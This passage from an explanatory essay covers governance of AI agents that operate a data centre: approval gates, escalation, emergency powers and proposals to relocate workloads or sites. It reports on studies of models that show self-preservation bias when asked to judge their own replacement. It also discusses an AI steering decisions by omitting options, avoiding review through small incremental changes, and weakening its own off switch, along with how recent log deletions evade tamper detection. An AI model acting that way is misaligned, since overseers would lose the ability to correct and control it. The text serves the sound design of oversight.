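Under the last restriction, an agent can never earn authority over the most serious changes. Malik and colleagues justify this by arguing that unpredictable systems should never authorise their own high-risk operations. That is a good reason to stop an agent from approving a change, but a weaker reason to stop it from requesting one, since people would still have to approve the request. A better argument is that a person who has to make the request must understand the problem well enough to do so, though this benefit disappears if they just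 paste in the agent's text.

The system has been in use for eight months, with more than 20 agents, 123 human users and 1,474 playbook runs. Malik and colleagues report that there were no unauthorised changes and that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. They also found that agents regularly try to use tools outside their permitted set, because the models hallucinate abilities they don't have. These are the company's own figures. They show that the permissions worked, but not whether the permitted changes were good or how often human approvers caught a harmful proposal.

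*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that can interrupt an agent at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. An "escalate" interruption suspends the agent until a higher authority answers. The authority can approve a narrower or modified version of the action, as the hall's engineer did. The authority can also be another agent or an automated workflow, so an owner who wants a human to decide has to specify a person.

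Much less of this design has been tested in practice. Tallam built its central decision software and tested it on simulated agents. The software calculated the correct permissions in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegator didn't have. Decisions typically took 5 to 15 millionths of a second. No live agent or human approver took part, so the results don't show whether people answer escalations in time or answer them well.

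One of Tallam's tests is relevant to approval records. Each log entry contained a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting an entry would break the chain. This detected only 88.2% of deletions, because the newest entries can be deleted without breaking the chain. Those are the entries that someone hiding a recent mistake would want to delete. Regularly certifying the end of the chain raised detection to 100%.

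Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose attaching human approval to the permission itself. When an agent requests an action, the software would return a decision and a list of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or notifying someone. The researchers work for SuperAgentX AI, which has a commercial interest in such software.

### When nobody answers

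If the AI asks to switch the power feed at 02:00 while the chief engineer is asleep, her silence must not count as consent. Staff are most likely to leave a request unanswered when they are absent or overwhelmed, and those are bad times to make an unreviewed change.

Designers can accidentally let an AI act without approval. Tallam also defines a "pause" with an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes. That may suit a short wait for a second temperature reading. But if a programmer used a pause with a time limit for approvals, the AI would switch the feed when the time ran out, even if everyone who could approve the change was asleep. With "escalate", the agent waits for an answer, but the definition has no deadline, so the owner has to decide how long to wait and whom to ask next.

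If the transformer has about an hour before its protective relay disconnects it, the request could go to the chief engineer at once, her deputy after ten minutes, and the on-call manager after twenty. An approval that arrives after the request has expired shouldn't trigger the change. The AI would have to submit a new request with current readings.

While the AI waits for approval, it should leave the electrical arrangement alone but keep taking the protective steps that people have already approved, such as slowing the servers to reduce the load on the transformer. If that isn't enough, the relay will cut power to the hall, causing an outage that the AI might have prevented by changing the arrangement without approval. An owner who adopts this rule has to accept that risk. If such outages happen often, the owner should hire more on-call staff or approve a narrow emergency action in advance.

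### When people and the AI disagree

After a refusal, the AI shouldn't be able to keep resubmitting the same proposal. If reviewers catch a harmful proposal half the time and each review is independent, the proposal has a 94% chance of being approved within four attempts. The AI should need new evidence to try again, and the next reviewer should see the earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

The AI may still be right when a person refuses a change it proposed. It should be able to send its objection to a second person, as long as it can't make the refused change itself. If the refusal leaves a transformer overheating, the shift team needs to know that the AI expects a failure within the hour.

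When the AI and the independent check disagree, someone should take another measurement before anyone votes. If two approvers disagree, the change should normally wait. But waiting can cause harm when equipment is failing, so the owner should name one person in advance who can settle urgent disputes.

### Emergency powers

The chemical safety rule requires employers to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign the shutdown to qualified operators. The hall's owner could similarly give an AI a few emergency actions, each with a trigger, a limit and an expiry time. For example, the chief engineer might give the AI advance permission to join the water loops if a chiller fails and the air reaches 31 °C. The permission would expire after two hours.

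Instruments that the AI doesn't control should trigger any extra powers it gets in an emergency. An AI that could declare an emergency itself would in effect set its own limits.

People need broader powers, because some emergencies won't match any trigger. In the system that Malik and colleagues describe, only humans have "break-glass" access, which lets them work on network devices directly. Each agent, however, acts on behalf of a particular person who must have an active session, so agents may be unavailable for incidents after hours, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge. An owner who relies on such agents in emergencies needs someone logged in at all hours.

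Emergency changes also need a time limit. The appendix to the chemical rule warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent if nobody controls them. If the loops are still joined when the two hours run out, the AI shouldn't extend its own permission. Closing the valve automatically could be dangerous if the hall still needs the extra cooling. The chief engineer should have to choose between separating the loops and putting the new arrangement through full approval.

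### Large changes in small pieces

Suppose the owner lets the AI move up to 100 kW a day between the power feeds without asking. If it moves one 80 kW row each day, it will have moved the whole hall by the tenth day, though no single step needed approval. Moving one row may have looked like the best allowed action each morning, even if the AI never intended to avoid review.

Tallam discusses a similar problem, in which a customer-service agent could replace one large refund with several small credits. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that gives away value, whatever tool the agent uses. That closes the loophole, but it means a person must review every $5 credit.

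Reviewing the agent's whole plan before it starts would avoid this, because the reviewer would see that moving ten rows means moving the hall. But Tallam notes that few of today's agent systems let outside software intervene when the agent forms its plan. Reviewing a plan also doesn't help if the agent makes a new decision each day.

A running total, like the one for water temperature, works in both cases. For the power feeds, it should count from the last arrangement a person approved and should not reset at midnight. With a limit of 100 kW, the AI could move one row but would have to ask before moving a second.

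The total should also be counted per piece of equipment, across all agents, rather than separately for each agent. Otherwise ten agents could each move one row. Malik and colleagues set their policies separately for each agent and acknowledge that these don't fully cover cases where one agent acts on another's output.

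## Proposals to relocate workloads, servers or a whole site

Moving a row to another power feed leaves its servers, their data and the people who look after them in the same building. An AI might also propose moving any of these somewhere else. "Relocation" can mean four different things, which need different approval (the times are rough estimates):

| What moves | Time to reverse | People affected | Who must agree |
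|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | Minutes to hours | The jobs' owners and the receiving site | The chief engineer, the jobs' owners and the receiving site |
| Servers | Weeks | Tenants who use them, technicians at both sites | The servers' owner, both site managers and the tenants |
| A whole facility | Years, if ever | Staff, tenants, utilities and neighbours | The company's board, tenants, grid companies and planning authorities |
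| The AI's own software or machines | Minutes, if the old machine is still ready | Everyone who relies on the AI or its off switch | The chief engineer and safety manager, without relying on the AI's analysis |

### How software moves jobs between sites

An AI may propose moving workloads because electricity is cheaper or cleaner at another site, the local grid is short of power, or a heat wave is straining the cooling. Google announced in 2021 that it could move computing jobs between its data centres to use cleaner power. Koningstein (2021) explains in *We now do more computing where there’s cleaner energy* that Google's software forecasts a day ahead how much each grid will rely on carbon-intensive power, then reserves computing capacity hour by hour where the power is cleanest. Google started with media processing, such as encoding YouTube videos, which can run in many places.

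Google later adapted the software to help grids under stress. Mehra and Hasegawa (2023), in *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers*, describe how it works:

1. A grid operator warns Google of an event such as a winter storm.
2. An algorithm writes hour-by-hour instructions for the affected data centres to limit non-urgent work.
3. The work waits until the event is over or, where feasible, runs at a data centre on a different grid.

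*A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had promised US utilities up to a gigawatt of such reductions. In return, it can connect new data centres to the grid sooner. Google won't disclose the exact terms, according to *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026). An AI that sends jobs to a site with such a contract has to treat the promised reduction as a limit, even if that site has the cheapest power.

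Learning systems can also choose when a job runs. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Carbon-Efficient Liquid-Cooled Data Center Clusters* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2025) simulated data centres in New York, California and Georgia. A top-level agent divided the work among the sites based on weather, carbon intensity and available resources. An agent at each site could then queue non-critical jobs until the local grid was cleaner. Coordinating these agents is difficult, because the top-level agent may send a job to Georgia for its clean power at noon, and Georgia's agent may then delay it until evening.

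Without these agents, the simulated sites emitted 3,845 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The top-level agent alone reduced this to 3,515. Adding separately trained site agents made almost no difference (3,512), but training all the agents together reduced emissions to 3,435 tonnes, 11% below the baseline. If the agents work well only together, replacing one is a reason to retest the whole group.

These savings depend on what the simulation includes. Sarkar and colleagues account for transferring work between sites. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) finds that sending data over long distances itself causes significant carbon emissions, so an optimiser that leaves them out will move too many jobs.

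Work can move between sites without anyone proposing it, as a field test shows. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran the same language model on 80 processors in Virginia and 80 in Illinois, then capped the power of the Virginia processors for three hours. Responses there slowed, so a load balancer, which distributes requests according to each site's response time, sent more of them to Illinois. Power use in Illinois rose by 3.1 kW, and users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a reply to begin. An owner who lets an AI cap processor power without asking may therefore also be letting it move work to another state.

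Several of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells this kind of software. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, so the test didn't involve customers' data, although the researchers write in their introduction that they moved "live" traffic.

Most work is harder to move than Google's video encoding. *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only about 3% of global data centre capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030, because 87% will run services that must respond instantly. *CarbonEdge* (2025) notes that sending interactive requests to distant sites adds delay. The Virginia test suggests that some of this work can move, but the owner of a shared building may have no right to move it. pv magazine's *Grid operators may reduce renewables penetration if data center growth continues unchecked* (2026) reports that, according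 to European grid operators, tenants' control limits flexibility at colocation sites, where customers rent space for their computing. Most European data centres are colocation sites.

### Where data may go

The law can bar a particular job from a site with cheap, clean power. Koningstein mentions that privacy laws limit where Google's jobs can run. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets personal data move freely between member states. Transfers outside the European Economic Area need a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or approved contract terms. Some countries, including China and Russia, require certain data to stay on servers within their borders. A tenant's contract can restrict where its jobs run more tightly than any of these laws.

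An AI can't reliably tell from a job's files where the job is allowed to run. The tenant or a lawyer should label each job with its permitted locations, and separate software should keep any unlabelled job where it is. Bringing a job back may not undo an illegal transfer, since copies can remain in the other site's backups.

Customers may also care where their workloads run when the law doesn't restrict location. ITPro's *UK firms ponder offshoring AI workloads as energy costs surge* reports a survey by CUDO Compute, a company that sells computing capacity. A fifth of the British firms surveyed had moved some work abroad because of energy costs, but a third said they prioritised regionally controlled computing even if it cost more. An AI that moved work to wherever electricity was cheapest would go against the preference of that second group.

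### Moving the servers themselves

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical Server Relocation*, propose moving old, inefficient servers to places with cleaner or cheaper power and newer ones to places where power is dirty or expensive. They illustrate the idea with two sites that each do one unit of work on old servers and one on new ones. The old servers need 1 unit of energy for this and the new ones 0.1. Electricity in Virginia produces about three times as much carbon as in California, so total emissions are

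(1 + 0.1) × 1 + (1 + 0.1) × 3 = 4.4

If California takes all the old servers and Virginia all the new ones, emissions fall to

(1 + 1) × 1 + (0.1 + 0.1) × 3 = 2.6

That is a 41% reduction, with each site doing as much work as before.

For a larger case, Liu and colleagues modelled ten data centres at locations based on Microsoft's sites in the United States, Europe and Asia. Their model sets the number of servers of each type at each site. It minimises running costs plus a penalty for moving servers, without retiring any servers or exceeding a site's power capacity. Companies keep the real distribution of servers secret, so the researchers assumed that every site began with the same mix of server models from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

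One study found possible savings of roughly 20% in carbon, over 50% in water and 20% in electricity costs. These are upper limits, because the study set the penalty for moving servers to zero and minimised carbon, water and cost in separate runs. An owner can't expect all three savings at once, and in some cases the lowest-carbon arrangement raised the electricity bill.

The savings also depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that each site needed to keep only half its computing capacity, so much of the work could move with the servers. The second is that each site could draw 50% more power than before, which would be hard to arrange where the grid is congested. The study makes a reasonable case for looking into server moves, but it doesn't show that any particular move would be worthwhile.

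The main results leave out several difficulties of a real move. Other servers have to take over the work while technicians unplug and ship the ones being moved. Programs tuned for one type of processor may run slowly on another. Newer processors can also change the best arrangement within a few years, so the owner may have to pay for another move.

### What a site optimiser leaves out

An AI that minimises the cost of electricity might recommend closing the imaginary data hall and rebuilding it where power is cheaper. Its calculation would probably omit several things:

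- Staff: Technicians who don't move take their knowledge of the plant with them. Many countries also require employers to consult workers or give notice before large layoffs.
- Tenants: Some may need to stay close to their users, and others may leave when their contracts allow it.
- Local utilities: A grid company may have built lines to serve the hall. If the hall closes, the remaining customers may have to pay for them.
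- Permits: The new site needs planning permission, and neighbours may oppose it over water use or electricity bills.
- Data-location law: A tenant's data may have to stay in its present country.

A data centre can take longer to connect to the grid than to build. In *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield give a development time of 6 to 36 months, but cite average waits for a grid connection of four years in Europe and seven to ten years in hubs such as Ireland and the Netherlands. An owner who gave up the hall's connection might wait just as long for a new one.

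The AI is right, however, to ignore sunk cost, the money already spent on the old hall, because no decision will recover it. The AI still has to count the rent due on the hall, the resale value of the equipment and the value of the grid connection, since the decision affects all three. People often keep a bad site because they spent a lot on it, so an AI that ignores past spending could be useful.

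### Is proposing a power?

Some engineers would let an AI propose anything, because a proposal changes nothing until a person accepts it. An AI may also find options that people miss. Liu and colleagues say that researchers had largely overlooked moving servers between sites, and an AI limited to a list of familiar remedies couldn't have suggested it. A ban on proposals could also keep operators from hearing about problems the AI has predicted, such as a server hall that will overheat every summer from 2030.

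But whoever chooses the options has some control over the result. Suppose the AI asks three directors whether to move the hall or leave it as it is. They could also refit it, but the AI doesn't mention that. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refit | Stay | Move |
| B | Refit | Move | Stay |
| C | Move | Refit | Stay |

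When the AI offers only "move" or "stay", two of the three voters, B and C, choose to move. Refitting would have beaten moving by two votes to one and staying by three to none. The AI changed the outcome by leaving out refitting, though it didn't lie or exceed its authority.

A recommendation can also sway people who know they have other options. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from an AI and could revise their choice. On average, the two groups' final portfolios differed by 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation had no detectable effect on this difference.

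These participants had made their own choices before they saw the AI's. Evidently this precaution doesn't remove the AI's influence, though we can't tell from the experiment how much it reduced that influence. Some influence is desirable, since people should move towards good advice. But it is worrying that two models given the same information recommended quite different levels of risk, and participants shifted their portfolios accordingly.

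*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or a person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Neither experiment involved a board deciding where to put a data centre, but together they suggest that an AI's influence depends on the decision, and that asking directors whether they found the AI convincing is a poor way to measure that influence.

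Proposals also take time to assess. If engineers, lawyers and accountants need 200 hours to assess a site move, an AI that proposes one every week creates 10,400 hours of work a year, enough for about six full-time staff, and leaves those people less time for the proposals that matter.

Requiring the AI to include alternatives helps only a little if the AI also writes them, because it could present its preferred option beside two that nobody would choose. A better rule is for the engineers to write at least one alternative before they see the AI's proposal. They should also estimate the cost of "no change" as carefully as that of the other options, because staying in the hall can become more expensive as power prices rise or chillers age.

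An independent costing is the stronger remedy for wrong or missing numbers. The people doing it should start from the question ("how should we reduce the hall's power bill?") and make their own estimate before they see the AI's answer. If they start from the AI's spreadsheet, they will probably check its figures and miss the costs it left out. An independent costing takes too long for a job move that lasts four hours, but it is little work compared with closing a site.

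Proposing is a limited power. It seems reasonable to let the AI propose job moves freely and site moves only a few times a year, except when there is an urgent danger. People should decide which options reach the board.

### When the AI has a stake in the answer

Suppose the AI runs on a machine in a locked cabinet in the hall, and proposes moving its software to a cloud provider to reduce downtime. An engineer could no longer cut its power by hand, and if the network failed, a stop command might not reach it. The monitoring logs might also go to another team. If the AI's goal is to maximise its own availability, it may treat a working off switch only as a possible cause of downtime.

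This is a conflict of interest even if the AI has no wish to survive. Its advice affects whether people can correct it, and its analysis may be biased towards the option that makes correction harder.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for a similar bias. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of benchmark results for an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement. They told the model in one run that it was the installed system and in another that it was the replacement. They then counted how often it recommended keeping the installed system in the first run but replacing it in the second, although the benchmark results were identical.

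Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in this way in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the bias isn't inevitable. It was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. In those cases, models in the installed role often cited switching costs or operational risks that weren't in the data, and dismissed the same costs when in the other role. More reasoning before answering reduced the bias. For example, one version of Qwen3-30B reversed its advice in 76.6% of cases, and a version built for longer reasoning did so in 33.2%.

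The models may have been arguing for the side they were given, as a lawyer would, so the test doesn't show that they want to survive. It was also about software upgrades, not off switches or monitoring. But for the hall's owner, the motive matters less than the finding that a model's advice can depend on its own role in the decision.

People who don't rely on the AI's analysis should assess any proposal that affects where the AI runs, who monitors it or who can switch it off. Reviewers who rely on that analysis could check every calculation and still accept a biased choice of what to calculate. A second copy of the same model isn't an independent assessor. The assessors need their own drawings, cost estimates and measurements of how often the current machine fails.

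The hall's owner could treat these as reserved changes, which only a person may propose. If the AI detects a failing disk in its own machine, it should report the fault and let an engineer decide whether to propose a move. If she proposes one and the assessors agree, she should test the new off switch before the AI controls any equipment from its new location. She should also shut down the old copy, because two running copies might send conflicting commands to the same chiller.

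Some conflicts of interest are hard to spot. For example, a proposal to empty row seven to save power looks like an ordinary job move, but row seven might host the software that monitors the AI. The owner needs a list of the machines, network links and logs that supervision depends on. Separate software should compare every proposal with that list, since the AI shouldn't decide whether it has a conflict.

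### A job move and a site move

Suppose the grid company asks for a 200 kW cut in the hall's power use from 17:00 to 21:00 tomorrow. The AI proposes delaying 120 kW of video encoding until night and moving the other 80 kW of work, which has to finish by midnight, to a sister site.

Separate software checks the labels and finds that 10 kW of the work to be moved uses hospital images that may not leave the building. It also confirms that the proposal doesn't affect the AI's supervision. The AI changes its plan so that it moves only 70 kW and saves the other 10 kW by slowing down some training jobs. The sister site's operator confirms that it has the spare power and hasn't promised its own grid company a reduction in power use for the same hours. The tenants have already agreed to such moves in their contracts.

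This is the first job move between the two sites, so the chief engineer reviews it as a significant change. Her approval lasts until midnight. The software saves each job's progress, starts one small job at the sister site, and moves the rest if that job runs normally. The hall keeps its saved copies until the work is finished, so the jobs can restart there if the sister site fails. Afterwards, the sister site deletes the tenants' data and confirms the deletion. After several successful moves, the engineer could give advance approval for moving labelled jobs up to 80 kW.

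The site move takes much longer to assess. The AI reports that power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in another region, compared with 9 cents at the hall. The hall draws 960 kW on average, including cooling and other overheads, so moving would save about $336,000 a year. The AI estimates that moving would cost $2 million, which the savings would repay in six years.

Because the move would also relocate the AI and its off switch, the board appoints a team that doesn't use the AI's analysis. The team adds $1.2 million in costs for layoffs, remaining rent and running both halls during the changeover, which extends the payback period to nine and a half years. It then talks to the ten tenants and learns that two would leave. The loss of $100,000 in annual profit from each would reduce the yearly gain to $136,000 and extend the payback period to more than 23 years. The new site would also have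 to wait four years for a grid connection.

The hall's engineers wrote an alternative before they read the AI's proposal. A $300,000 cooling refit would save 80 kW, worth about $63,000 a year at the current electricity price. It would pay for itself in under five years, and nobody would have to move. The board rejects the site move and approves the refit.
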